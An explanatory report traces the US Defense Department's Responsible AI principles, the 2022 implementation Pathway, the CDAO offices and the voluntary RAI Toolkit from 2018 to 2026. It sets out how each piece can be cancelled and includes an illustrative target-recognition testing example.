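# Have the Pentagon's Responsible AI Offices and Toolkits Lasted Across Administrations?

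## What the Pentagon set up between 2018 and 2024, and what it means for it to last

Responsible AI is the US Department of Defense's name for the principles, staff and tools it uses to try to keep its artificial intelligence safe, lawful and trustworthy. The department (DoD, or the Pentagon, with the secondary title Department of War since September 2025) adopted five AI Ethical Principles in February 2020. Over the next four years it added a plan with 64 tasks, an office to run the plan and a toolkit for the teams that build and buy AI systems. Those teams work on far more than weapons, and by February 2026 DoD had reported 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

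In 2025 and 2026 a new administration cut staff, moved the office and rewrote the department's AI strategy. Whether the earlier work lasted depends a good deal on the part in question, because DoD built the parts at different times and under different presidents.

### Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

The history begins in April 2017, when Bob Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up Project Maven, a team that would field software to detect and classify objects in drone footage and alert the analysts watching it. Work's memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), set a pace of 90-day sprints, starting with the campaign against ISIS, and contained nothing about ethics or safety.

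Google held one of the contracts, and some 4,000 of its employees signed a petition calling on the company to withdraw, as Klare recounts in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019). Google then announced that it would not renew. DoD's leaders knew they would need talent from Silicon Valley, and in Klare's account they feared more refusals. Jim Mattis, the Secretary of Defense, therefore asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory panel, to draft ethical principles for military AI. So the principles were from the start partly meant to persuade engineers and their employers to work with the Pentagon.

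While the board worked, DoD built its first central AI office. On 27 June 2018 Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed a memo creating the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The same board had proposed the idea in 2016, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. The center was mainly meant to get AI tools into use faster and stop the services from duplicating each other's work. It reported to the Chief Information Officer, Dana Deasy, and the services had to coordinate with him on any AI project above $15 million a year. Project Maven became its first big initiative. This time the memo mentioned ethics, and its opening paragraph, which Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) quotes, called for "boldness and alacrity" and a "strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety". The center's first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (no relation),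 came straight from running Project Maven, he told a Senate subcommittee (Shanahan, 2019).

Congress acted the same summer through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law with which it directs DoD. The act for fiscal year 2019 required the department to name a senior official for AI. According to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018), that official's duties included working with others in DoD on "appropriate ethical, legal, and other policies" for AI in operations. Congress left the content of those policies to the department, so a later Secretary could rewrite all of them and still comply with the act.

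### The five principles

The Defense Innovation Board, chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, spent 15 months developing its principles for AI. It heard from more than 100 experts, collected almost 200 pages of public comments and tested its draft in a classified "red team" session and a tabletop exercise. It published the *AI Principles* on 31 October 2019. Mark Esper, by then Secretary of Defense, adopted a revised version in a memorandum of 21 February 2020.

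The adopted text is five sentences long. In plain words, and applied to software like Project Maven's that flags vehicles in drone video, it comes to this:

- *Responsible*: people use judgement and care with AI, and stay answerable for developing, fielding and using it. A named official approves the vehicle detector for use, and an analyst who passes on a false alert cannot put the mistake down to the machine.
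- *Equitable*: DoD takes deliberate steps to keep unintended bias low. The developers check whether the detector takes civilian pickups for military trucks more often in one region than in another, and retrain it if it does.
- *Traceable*: the people involved understand the system well enough for their jobs, and an auditor can follow how the team made it. The team keeps a record of which footage went into each version and who labelled it.
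- *Reliable*: every system has a defined use, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within that use for as long as it is in service. A team that tested its detector on desert footage by day tests it again before anyone flies it over snow or at night.
- *Governable*: DoD builds systems so that unintended consequences come to light and people can switch the system off. If a new camera makes the detector flag every shed as a truck, the operator notices, turns it off and goes back to the raw video.

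The details about trucks and sheds are illustrations. The principles set no permitted error rate or minimum time for an analyst to look at an alert, and they name no office whose approval a program needs. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) criticized this lack of detail and noted that "appropriate levels of judgment" could be read in many ways. The complaint is fair, but a five-sentence text covering everything from payroll software to targeting could hardly be precise, and it was always going to depend on the more detailed guidance DoD wrote under it.

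Esper's version made small changes to the board's draft that mostly weakened it. The board had wanted human beings to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their use, but DoD dropped the word "outcomes". The board had also wanted DoD to "avoid" bias that would inadvertently harm people, and DoD promised to "minimize" it. On the governable principle, Klare reports that an early draft called only for an ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. Some board members thought this left too much to chance and got the board to specify "human or automated" shutdown. The adopted text went back to the simpler wording and also dropped the board's reference to "escalatory" behaviour, which arms control groups had cared about most. However, DoD strengthened the principles by changing the board's "should" to "will".

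The board also attached twelve recommendations. In the first, it asked the JAIC to advise the Secretary on the policy documents needed "to ensure the lasting nature" of the principles. In others, it called for a senior steering committee under the Deputy Secretary, a classification of DoD's AI uses by ethical, safety and legal risk, and better methods for testing AI.

All of this happened under a Republican president. The Department of Defense's announcement of 24 February 2020, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, presents the principles as closely aligned with the first Trump administration's AI policy. Esper's statement in it begins with the need to "accelerate the adoption of AI" before turning to lawful behaviour. In *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a department news story from the same week, Jack Shanahan predicted that whichever nation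 successfully put AI principles into practice would lead in AI for many years.

### The 2021 memo, the CDAO and the Pathway

Fifteen months later, Kathleen Hicks, Deputy Secretary of Defense under President Biden, reaffirmed the principles almost word for word in a memorandum of 26 May 2021. *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021) specifies that they cover AI of any scale, in both combat and back-office work.

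Hicks then set out six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice:

- RAI Governance: oversight bodies and clear rules, for DoD as a whole and within each component (DoD's word for a major organisation inside it, such as a military service or a combatant command).
- Warfighter Trust: training, testing and monitoring, so that the people who use a system know how far to believe it.
- AI Product and Acquisition Lifecycle: tools and guidance for building and buying AI, from first design to retirement.
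- Requirements Validation: Responsible AI in the formal statements of what a new system must be able to do.
- Responsible AI Ecosystem: work with allies, universities and industry, including on international norms.
- AI Workforce: hiring, training and keeping people who can do all this.

Hicks created the Responsible AI Working Council to turn the tenets into tasks. The military departments and more than a dozen other offices each had to send a representative at the level of a colonel or the civilian equivalent, senior enough to speak for an office but not to commit its budget. The council had 150 days, until late October 2021, to produce a final plan. Hicks signed the plan in June 2022, about eight months late.

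A reorganisation in between may explain some of the delay. On 8 December 2021 Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, used for both the official and the office) to succeed the JAIC. The JAIC had reported to the Chief Information Officer, but the CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025. Hicks later said that she wanted an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In the Department of Defense's *Memorandum on Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, she set 1 June 2022 as the date for full operation. Diane Staheli became the CDAO's chief of Responsible AI just weeks before that date, according to CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022), so the plan, the fully operating CDAO and its new Responsible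 AI chief all arrived at nearly the same time.

The plan is the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, or the Pathway for short, which the Department of Defense (2022) arranged around the six tenets. Each tenet has a goal. Under the goal come numbered tasks, which DoD calls lines of effort, and each task has an "office of primary responsibility", the organisation that must see it done. There are 64 in all. The numbers work like an address: 1.1.2 is the second task in the first group under the first tenet, governance. Some examples from that tenet:

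- 1.1.1: the CDAO fully staffs its own Responsible AI office, with people who know AI technology, policy, acquisition, workforce matters and governance.
- 1.2.3: the Responsible AI lead in each component reports within six months on whatever stands in the way, such as missing infrastructure for audits, and updates the report every year.
- 1.4.2: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, with the CDAO, adds guidance on the principles to Directive 3000.09, DoD's rules on autonomy in weapon systems.

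An outsider can check these tasks. Others are less definite. Line of effort 1.4.1 tells the CDAO to "explore whether" DoD needs a procedure for reviewing combat systems against the principles, and the CDAO can complete that task by deciding that none is needed. Few of the governance tasks have deadlines.

Much of the plan depends on the component leads. Under line of effort 1.1.2, every organisation on the Working Council had to appoint or hire one, with adequate authority and staff. The leads report to the council, which reports to a four-star-level body that the CDAO runs. That body reports to the Deputy Secretary when necessary. The Pathway also promised to make the council permanent and give it a charter. But GAO points out that the Pathway left each component to find the people and resources for its own tasks. The central office could therefore issue guidance and track progress, but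 completing the tasks was largely up to each component.

By December 2022, Staheli's team was already using an existing DoD search tool to gather data for the inventory of AI projects in line of effort 1.2.4, according to the same CDAO interview. The RAI Toolkit, which program teams use to apply the principles to their own systems, came out in 2023, and a version for generative AI came out in December 2024. DoD gave the CDAO a permanent charter in November 2024.

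The Pathway justifies these measures as a way to gain speed, saying that the plan "helps to eliminate uncertainty and hesitancy" and so "enables us to move faster". The reasoning is that commanders won't use a tool they don't trust, however good it is. Testing, documentation and training give them grounds for trust, or show that trust would be a mistake. Tools that have earned trust spread quickly, and the forces that use them gain an advantage. CDAO's *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022) expresses the same idea in the phrase "a journey to trust". Hicks and her colleagues also gave other reasons, including democratic values and the confidence of allies, but speed is the reason the Biden-era plan shares with Esper's announcement.

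An office that exists to speed up AI adoption may appeal to a Secretary who cares about little else. But the claim that safeguards save time depends on how organisations behave, and an official who thinks the paperwork takes more time than the trust saves can use the Pathway's own goal as a reason to cut it. The Republican origin of the principles also doesn't protect everything equally. The first Trump administration adopted five principles, each a sentence long, with the JAIC to coordinate their use. The council, the component leads, the 64 tasks and the toolkit all date from the Biden years, so one would expect them to be more vulnerable after 2025 than the principles themselves.

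### In force, staffed, used

A policy can last in three senses, and it may last in one but not another. It is in force if nobody with the authority to cancel it has done so. It is staffed if DoD employs people to carry it out. It is used if some program team tests, documents, changes or drops a system because of it.

The gap between text and practice was familiar well before 2025. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) warned that it is often hard to turn high-level principles into concrete actions, with DoD's principles among their examples. The paper came out of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in the same 2018 law, and most of it consists of engineering and oversight practices meant to close that gap.

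A policy can remain in force without being staffed or used. Under line of effort 1.2.1 of the Pathway, each component's Responsible AI lead reports to the CDAO at least once a year on its best AI projects, including how they failed and what fixed them. Suppose the lead in one service takes a buyout and nobody fills the post. The Pathway is still in force, but the service has no one to write the report. The policy is also no longer in use there, because no report arrives. If a team in another service then buys a vehicle detector that mistakes sheds for trucks, it learns nothing from the colleagues who solved that problem a year earlier. A search of DoD's published policies would show no change, because no official has signed one.

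There is at least a hint of this in the real record, in two GAO recommendations that are not about cancelled documents. Four years after the Pathway promised the Working Council a charter, GAO was still recommending that the CDAO settle who does what in its Responsible AI forum and how often the forum should meet. GAO also recommended that the CDAO address its Responsible AI workforce needs.

Cancelling a document can be less serious than it sounds. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 5105.89* (2024), the CDAO's charter, cancelled Hicks's December 2021 memo creating the office but also incorporated it, which left the office more firmly established than before. A document can also stay in force while a later one changes what its terms mean. The Secretary changed the meaning of "Responsible AI" this way in January 2026. Tools can also stay in use for a while after the staff who wrote them leave.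 A program team that has already built the toolkit's questions into its test plan can keep asking them until the technology changes and nobody is left to update them.

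## How a program team is meant to use the Responsible AI Toolkit

The RAI Toolkit, which the CDAO announced in November 2023, is a website with two parts. One is a long series of questions that a team answers as its AI project moves from first idea to retirement, and the other is a catalogue of about 70 tools that help the team answer them. According to the instructions in CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, it is open to any project that involves AI, from a large acquisition program to software that one person writes for a unit's own needs.

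In a large program, the program manager, who oversees the purchase, is the natural person to open the toolkit. The toolkit sorts its questions by job, including mission commander, lawyer, tester and data scientist. For each question, a chart called a RASCI matrix shows who does the work, who gives final approval, who helps, whom the team must consult first and who only needs to hear the result. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* explains that this spares program managers from having to know everything or chase experts for answers. In a team of one, the same person fills several of these roles, and the CDAO still advises going through all the steps.

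A team can start using the toolkit at any point in a project, though the CDAO recommends starting at the beginning and returning to it later. The team should address questions labeled "GATE" before moving to the next stage. A short version, RAI Toolkit LITE, contains only the most critical questions, built around those gates.

### What came from the Defense Innovation Unit

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which awards contracts for prototypes of commercial technology, started working on this problem in March 2020, a month after the department adopted its principles. It published its Responsible AI Guidelines in November 2021, written with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. A spokesperson quoted in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) called them "highly prescriptive and rooted in action", unlike most ethics guidelines.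 DIU's guidelines consist of worksheets for planning, development and deployment, which vendors and DoD staff fill in together.

The RAI Toolkit builds on those worksheets and uses the same basic method. The program team writes answers to questions about possible harms, ways of measuring performance, and monitoring, arranged by project stage. The toolkit has seven stages, compared with DIU's three. It also draws on the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and on IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for handling ethical concerns in system design.

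The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) tried its worksheets on real contracts and recorded how it went, so its experience is the best available guide to using such a procedure. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* covers 11 vendors. A worksheet took very roughly two to six hours, and more for risky projects. That is not much for a defence contract, but DIU still found the demand on people considerable, and it supported each project with a program manager, a technical expert and a dedicated Responsible AI team. Some vendors at first gave answers too short to judge. One didn't want to say how it checked for bias, for fear of revealing its algorithm, until DIU promised confidentiality and explained that it wanted a description of the metrics, not the source code.

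Vendors with a good grasp of Responsible AI also tended to perform better overall. This is weak evidence that the worksheets improved anything, because there were only 11 vendors and no comparison group, and competent companies are probably better at paperwork too.

The biggest problem came after deployment, when DoD often had neither the staff nor the tools to monitor a vendor's system and relied on the vendor to do it. DoD buyers rarely set aside money for monitoring. DIU knew of nobody in the defence sector who had audited an AI system already in use.

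### SHIELD, stage by stage

The toolkit's main assessment is called SHIELD, after six kinds of activity: Set Foundations, Hone Operationalizations, Improve & Innovate, Evaluate Progress, Log for Traceability, and Detect via Continuous Monitoring. In plain words, the team decides which rules and risks matter, finds ways to measure them, fixes what it can, tests the result, keeps records and watches the system in service. These activities are spread over seven stages, which CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists:

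1. *Intake.* The team looks up lessons from earlier projects, finds the laws and policies that apply, talks to the people affected and pins down the use case. The CDAO also asks for the root cause of the problem the AI is supposed to solve. The stage ends with a decision on whether to go on.
2. *Ideation.* The team turns military needs into technical requirements and assesses the risks, including what could happen if someone uses the system for another purpose. It then writes its Statements of Concern, settles who is responsible for what and decides when a human has to approve the system's actions.
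3. *Assessment.* Every requirement and every concern gets a measure of success and failure. The CDAO also has the team examine its data, plan how to stop the system or return to an earlier version, and ask whether AI suits the task at all.
4. *Development or acquisition.* The team builds or buys the system. If it buys, it settles matters such as access for auditing the model and who answers for a failure, and the CDAO asks whether team and vendor have budgeted for monitoring and retraining.
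5. *TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation). The team tests whether the system holds up under difficult conditions and attack.
6. *Integration and deployment.* Testing moves to the real hardware and setting. The CDAO asks whether training has taught users the system's limits, how people can report failures and what protections exist for whistleblowers.
7. *Use.* The team monitors the system, retrains it when necessary, plans its retirement and records what it learned.

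The team records each risk, or sometimes an opportunity, in a Statement of Concern, a note of one or two sentences with an estimate of its impact and likelihood. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* tells the team to give each statement a priority, propose ways to reduce the risk and start thinking about how to measure progress. The team then updates the list at later stages, so that early concerns are still on record when the system goes into service.

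The other documents include a risk assessment, a "data card" describing the data's origins and flaws, and a "model card" doing the same for the model. The CDAO expects them to be useful to lawyers and to the officials who grant an authority to operate, the formal permission to run a system on DoD networks. Senior leaders were to follow progress on an oversight dashboard, but *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* (Brooks, 2024) still listed it as in development in August 2024, nine months after the toolkit's launch.

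A team can use the site without an account and save its answers as a file on its own computer. The CDAO lets the team share that file with anyone it chooses. A team that works this way can therefore finish a careful assessment, or abandon one halfway, without any senior official finding out.

### The risk guide and the catalogue of tools

The Defense AI Guide on Risk, or DAGR, helps a team think of what could go wrong. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) presents it as the step that triggers a SHIELD assessment. Johnson was then acting chief of Responsible AI and the toolkit's chief architect.

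DAGR treats risk as a function of likelihood and consequence, the usual approach in risk management. Its more distinctive idea is that AI systems can pass risk to each other, depending on how heavily one relies on another. If one model sharpens drone images and a second looks for vehicles in them, a fault in the first can ruin the second's results, even if the second passed all its own tests. DAGR also has two checklists. STOPES covers the social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors a team should consider. DISARM (data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operations) is a hierarchy for deciding which risks to deal with first.

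The team turns to the catalogue once it knows what it needs to measure or fix. The CDAO gives the example of a team working on object detection and tracking that wants to satisfy the "governable" principle, which calls for systems that can detect unintended consequences. To help the system detect when its output may be unreliable, the toolkit directs the team to software that estimates the uncertainty of a model's answers, and to "out-of-distribution" detectors, which flag images that look unlike anything in the training data.

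Most of the catalogue is open-source software from outside DoD. The CDAO's *RAI Tools List* describes its entries as examples and says in capital letters that listing a tool does not mean endorsing it. A team that wants to use a tool must still get it through normal software approval. The CDAO planned to replace many of the listed tools with ones built or bought for DoD.

### An example: software that recognises targets

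Suppose a team is building automatic target recognition, software that marks possible military vehicles in drone video for an operator to check. The project and its numbers are invented. CDAO's *Examples of Statements of Concern* covers concerns such as leaks of personal data and open-source components that become outdated, but it has no entry on target recognition.

At the ideation stage, the team writes: "The software may mark civilian trucks as military vehicles, especially in surroundings missing from its training footage. Impact: very high. Likelihood: medium." The team proposes to collect more varied footage, add an out-of-distribution detector, and forbid use in surroundings where the software hasn't been tested.

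At the assessment stage, the team answers the toolkit's questions about how it will measure error rates, whether they differ between groups, and which kind of error is worse. The team turns its concern into a requirement that, in each of four settings, the software may mark at most 2 in every 100 civilian trucks as military and must find at least 90 in every 100 military vehicles. Testers later try the software on 1,000 civilian trucks per setting. It wrongly marks 8 in the desert by day, 12 in the desert at night, 12 in towns and 44 in snow. The average error rate, 76 out of 4,000 or 1.9%, is within the limit, but the software fails the requirement in snow, at 4.4%, so the team must either retrain it or keep it away from snow.

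Software can pass the test and still be wrong about most of the targets it marks. In a town with 1,000 civilian trucks and 10 military ones, for example, software with the permitted error rates would mark 20 civilian trucks and 9 military ones, so more than two thirds of its marks would be wrong. The toolkit mentions the trade-off between precision (the share of marks that are right) and recall (the share of real targets found), but it leaves the numbers to the team. A team that doesn't consider how many civilian trucks there are could set a threshold that looks strict, meet it and still send its operators mostly false targets.

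Next, the team uses the RASCI matrix to make its test lead responsible for the measurements and its program manager accountable for the decision to use the software. The team also fills in CDAO's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire*, naming, among others, the people who monitor for misuse and those who can access the models.

Finally, the team sets a trigger for the use stage. Every week an analyst checks 500 civilian trucks from recent footage. If the software has marked more than 15 of them as military, the program manager turns the marks off, and operators go back to the raw video until the team has found the cause. Software that just meets the 2% requirement would wrongly mark 10 of the 500 trucks on average. The team sets the limit higher to allow for random variation, but this software would still exceed it in about one week in twenty.

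All this is sensible engineering, and a good team might do it without a toolkit. The questions are mainly useful because they would make a hurried or inexperienced team think about snow before the first winter. But the trigger works only if somebody pays the analyst, and DIU's customers tended not to fund monitoring. It also depends on the program manager. If the count comes to 40 one week and the manager leaves the marks on, the toolkit provides no way to override that decision.

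### The generative AI version

The target recogniser performs one task, and each of its marks is right or wrong. Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to test this way. A chatbot that summarises a report can invent a fact, leave out a crucial one or present accurate facts in a misleading tone, so the team has to decide what counts as an error before it can set a threshold. The "reliable" principle also calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", which are hard to specify for a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

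The toolkit's original questions already touched on generative AI. One asks whether the human feedback used to fine-tune a model has the same flaws as other data. On 11 December 2024 the CDAO released a separate version, the GenAI Toolkit, to help carry out a department memorandum on "guidelines and guardrails" for governing generative AI. This version adds tools for checking generative AI systems and is more closely tied to a particular policy than the general toolkit was at its launch.

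The CDAO offers the toolkit for download on the page of its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a group it set up with DIU to speed up the use of generative AI. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists planned uses that range from office work, such as human resources and financial systems, to command and control, intelligence and weapons testing. The page is a good place for the toolkit because the people running pilots for these uses are the ones who need it, but they can easily ignore it because nothing on the page requires a pilot to use it.

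### Voluntary, and still online

The CDAO does not publicly describe either toolkit as mandatory. According to its instructions, the general toolkit is voluntary and "does not, in itself, possess any legal or policy authority". It was described on its home page as a self-assessment tool in September 2025, and the CDAO called it a "self-evaluation resource" in February 2026.

Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, came closer to an obligation. According to the CDAO, the January 2023 revision requires projects to show that they have plans for staying consistent with the AI Ethical Principles and the Pathway, which a team can do with the toolkit or in another way. Johnson and Hanna hoped to treat the directive as a "pathfinder" and put the same requirement into other policies. Contracts can also create obligations. DIU says that vendors may be contractually obliged to follow its guidelines,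 and that its acceptance of a completed worksheet usually shows they have done so. A program office could write the RAI Toolkit into a contract in the same way, so particular programs could require it even though it is voluntary for the department as a whole.

In December 2025 CDAO's *Responsible AI* still stated that the department doesn't develop or deploy AI unless it is aligned with the principles, and it presented the two toolkits as essential resources. A voluntary questionnaire can't establish that all of the department's AI meets this standard, because the teams most likely to fall short are free to skip it.

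Both toolkits had survived as of July 2026. The GenAI Toolkit was still available for download, and CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* still told organisations to ask whether they were using the RAI Toolkit effectively.

It is less clear whether anyone maintains them properly. By September 2025 someone had rewritten parts of the general toolkit, and its home page had begun to spell out "RAI" as "Reliable Artificial Intelligence". The CDAO's February 2026 page used "Responsible", but it also used the department's new secondary title, so someone was still editing it. More than two years after the launch, that page described the toolkit as a "minimum viable product", an early version with only the basic features. The download page for the GenAI Toolkit mentions no newer edition. The evidence suggests light upkeep, well short of the continuous improvement the CDAO promised.

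The revision changed the content as well as the name. The original ideation stage required the team to consider risks to society, the environment, and political and economic structures, with examples that included bias and human and civil rights. The revised text, CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, asks for "the full scope of potential risks" and leaves out those examples. It also omits the suggestion of a procedure for ethical trade-offs, a mention of "moral injuries" to the people using a system, and the question of how the team will measure its consistency with the principles. To prioritize risks, it now refers teams to a Joint Staff manual on risk analysis instead of DAGR.

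The revised version keeps much of the original, including the questions about error rates, unintended uses, human approval and Statements of Concern. Program reviews are still supposed to assess alignment with the principles. The team building the target recogniser could still follow every step of the example, but it would get fewer reminders to think about people outside the operation. The revised page gives no date for the changes, so they can't safely be attributed to the new administration.

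### Whether it helps anyone stop a project

Critics often say AI ethics toolkits turn ethics into technical work for individuals who lack the power to stop a project. An engineer can measure bias and write a model card, but can't tell a general that the system is a bad idea. On this view, the toolkit may even do harm, because extensive documentation makes a project look responsible.

The criticism about technical work is mostly unfair to the original RAI Toolkit. That version involves commanders, lawyers and future users, and its questions cover treaties, whistleblowers and remedies for people the system harms. They also cover whether the job needs AI at all, and a team can conclude that it doesn't. The criticism applies more to the revised version, which has lost much of the language on society and rights.

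It is harder to say who has the power to stop a project. Johnson and Hanna define the gates as "recommended considerations" for moving to the next phase. The list of roles includes an "AI Ethics and Risk Specialist", who has no veto. The toolkit does give someone final approval of each task, but in the example that person is the program manager, who also has a schedule to keep. The toolkit includes a question about whistleblower protections but provides none. DIU was frank about the limits of its own process, which it considered successful if a team had identified and documented problems, even if the team had not solved them.

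The best defence of the toolkit is that other people have the power to stop a project, and they need evidence to do it. An official deciding on an authority to operate can refuse, as can the reviewers of an autonomous weapon, and a test result showing 44 wrong marks in snow gives them a specific reason to. The revised version is better in one respect, because it asks the team to describe its discussions with the authorising official, which the original ideation questions did not. The CDAO also makes the less noble argument that good records let a project under scrutiny show its diligence quickly and get back to the mission. This may persuade a busy program manager to fill in the forms, but it applies equally to a project that ought to be stopped.

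## Finding out who can cancel each piece

How hard a safeguard is to remove depends largely on the kind of document behind it. Most of the Responsible AI pieces are closer to a web page, which anyone with editing rights can take down, than to a law, which Congress has to pass another law to undo.

### Six kinds of document, from hardest to easiest to undo

A *statute* is the hardest to cancel. Only Congress can repeal or amend it, by passing a bill that the President signs or by overriding a veto, though some statutes expire on a set date. DoD can ask for a repeal, but it has to obey the law until Congress agrees, and the process is public. Pete Hegseth, Secretary of Defense since January 2025, created a Barrier Removal Board in his 2026 AI strategy, but it can waive only non-statutory requirements.

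A President can revoke a *presidential order or memorandum* by signing another, without asking Congress. Executive orders normally appear in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, so outsiders can see when one is revoked, but a President does not have to publish every memorandum. President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, signed in October 2023, on his first day back in office in January 2025. None of the Responsible AI pieces is a presidential order.

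Below that are DoD's own formal rules, which it calls issuances. The most senior kind is the *directive*, which the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs. An instruction covers a narrower field, and the official in charge of that field signs it, usually an under secretary. The rulebook for both is the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026). To cancel an issuance that nothing will replace, the office that sponsors it has to:

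1. send the proposal to every organisation that reviewed the last version, and in all cases to the inspector general and the Director of Administration and Management;
2. get DoD's lawyers to confirm that the cancellation is legally sufficient;
3. get approval. If nobody objected, the sponsoring office's own chief of staff can give it. If somebody did, the decision goes to an official at least as senior as the one who signed the original.

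The sponsor can proceed despite an objection but has to explain both sides to the person who decides. The standard timetable allows 51 working days, though the head of the division that runs the process can permit shortcuts. A directive's defenders inside DoD therefore get about ten weeks and a formal chance to object. The sponsor must also consult other federal agencies with a stake in the document, but the rulebook doesn't require anyone to tell Congress or the public beforehand. A separate statute can add that duty, as one does for changes to Directive 3000.09. Outsiders can look up cancelled issuances in a searchable DoD database.

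A *memo from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary* can also set policy for the whole department without any of these steps. The Secretary, or the Deputy Secretary with the Secretary's backing, can replace one by signing another. The rulebook requires no consultation, legal review or notice to anyone outside the department. It also makes these memos hard to follow, since DoD posts them where only people with its Common Access Card can read them, and an office needs permission to publish one. Memos can also set short deadlines. Hegseth's January AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) gave every military department, combatant command and agency 30 days to name at least three projects that would follow the lead of the strategy's priority projects.

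A *strategy document* is not an issuance, even if the Deputy Secretary has signed it. A later strategy can supersede it in one sentence. According to GAO, DoD's November 2023 AI strategy superseded both the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy.

Finally, whoever runs the site can rewrite or delete a *web toolkit* without a signature or an announcement. The CDAO's undated revision of the RAI Toolkit is an example.

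The order is a guide to legal force, but in practice a memo can change where an office sits before the directive that charters it is updated. On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering by memo. The CDAO's charter is a directive, so it needed updating to match. A year later officials told GAO they were still coordinating the update and expected to finish by April 2027, 20 months after the move.

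### Where each Responsible AI piece stands

| Piece | Instrument | Issuer | Who can cancel it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior official for AI (2018) | Statute, section 238 | Congress | Congress | In force; the CDAO fills the role |
| AI model assessment team (2025) | Statute, section 1533 | Congress | Congress | In force; the team ends by 2030 |
| CDAO charter (2024) | Directive | Secretary's office | Secretary or Deputy Secretary, if anyone objects | In force; update due by April 2027 |
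| AI Ethical Principles (2020) | Memo | Secretary Esper | Secretary, or Deputy Secretary with the Secretary's backing | No known cancellation; Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI" in January 2026 |
| Six tenets and Working Council (2021) | Memo | Deputy Secretary Hicks | Secretary or Deputy Secretary | No known cancellation |
| The Pathway (2022) | Strategy document | Deputy Secretary Hicks | Secretary or Deputy Secretary, or a later strategy | No known cancellation |
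| RAI Toolkit (2023) | Website | CDAO | CDAO | Online in July 2026, after a revision |
| GenAI Toolkit (2024) | Download | CDAO | CDAO | Online in July 2026 |

There is no known public cancellation of the 2020 memo, the 2021 memo or the Pathway, but this is only limited evidence that they remain in force. DoD keeps memos like these two behind card access, so Hegseth or Feinberg could have cancelled either without the public knowing. The Pathway is not an issuance, so it may not appear in the cancellation database even if it is cancelled.

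Other signs are indirect. The CDAO is unlikely to have published its December 2025 statement about the principles if it knew of a cancellation, but that was a month before Hegseth's strategy. The operational test office's notice announcing the Pathway, DOT&E's *DoD has released a new strategy and implementation pathway for "responsible AI"* (2022), was still online in August 2026, but old news items often stay up long after a policy has ended. A DoD employee with an access card could probably find out in a few minutes whether the two memos have been cancelled. Anyone else has to ask the department, file a freedom of information request or persuade a member of Congress to ask.

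Hegseth may also have had little reason to cancel Esper's memo, since staff will follow his own 2026 memo wherever the two conflict.

The Responsible AI Division isn't in the table because it is a unit inside the CDAO, which can probably merge or close it in an internal reorganisation. The component lead posts aren't in the table either, because each component can stop filling its own.

### What Congress has enacted

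Some statutes require that an office or a title exist, while others require that somebody do a particular job. A department can satisfy a law that requires a title by giving it to someone with no staff, but when a law lists tasks, an auditor can check whether they were done.

Section 238 of the fiscal 2019 National Defense Authorization Act provides for a senior official for AI but only loosely defines that official's duty on ethical policy.

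Section 903 of the fiscal 2020 act gives the Chief Data Officer principal responsibility for making common, usable data sets available across the department. It protects the officer's title and job, but that job is data management. The section also requires the data officer to report through the Chief Information Officer. When Hicks created the CDAO in 2021, she wanted the data officer to work for it, which conflicted with that requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service, she made the data officer "operationally aligned" to the CDAO and left the official reporting line where Congress had put it. So an administration that strongly favoured Responsible AI also followed the letter of a statute while organising the work differently.

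Section 235 of the fiscal 2021 act required DoD to assess whether it had the expertise and resources to ensure that the AI it buys is ethically and responsibly developed. The assessment was a one-time study, and the section created no continuing duty to act on the findings.

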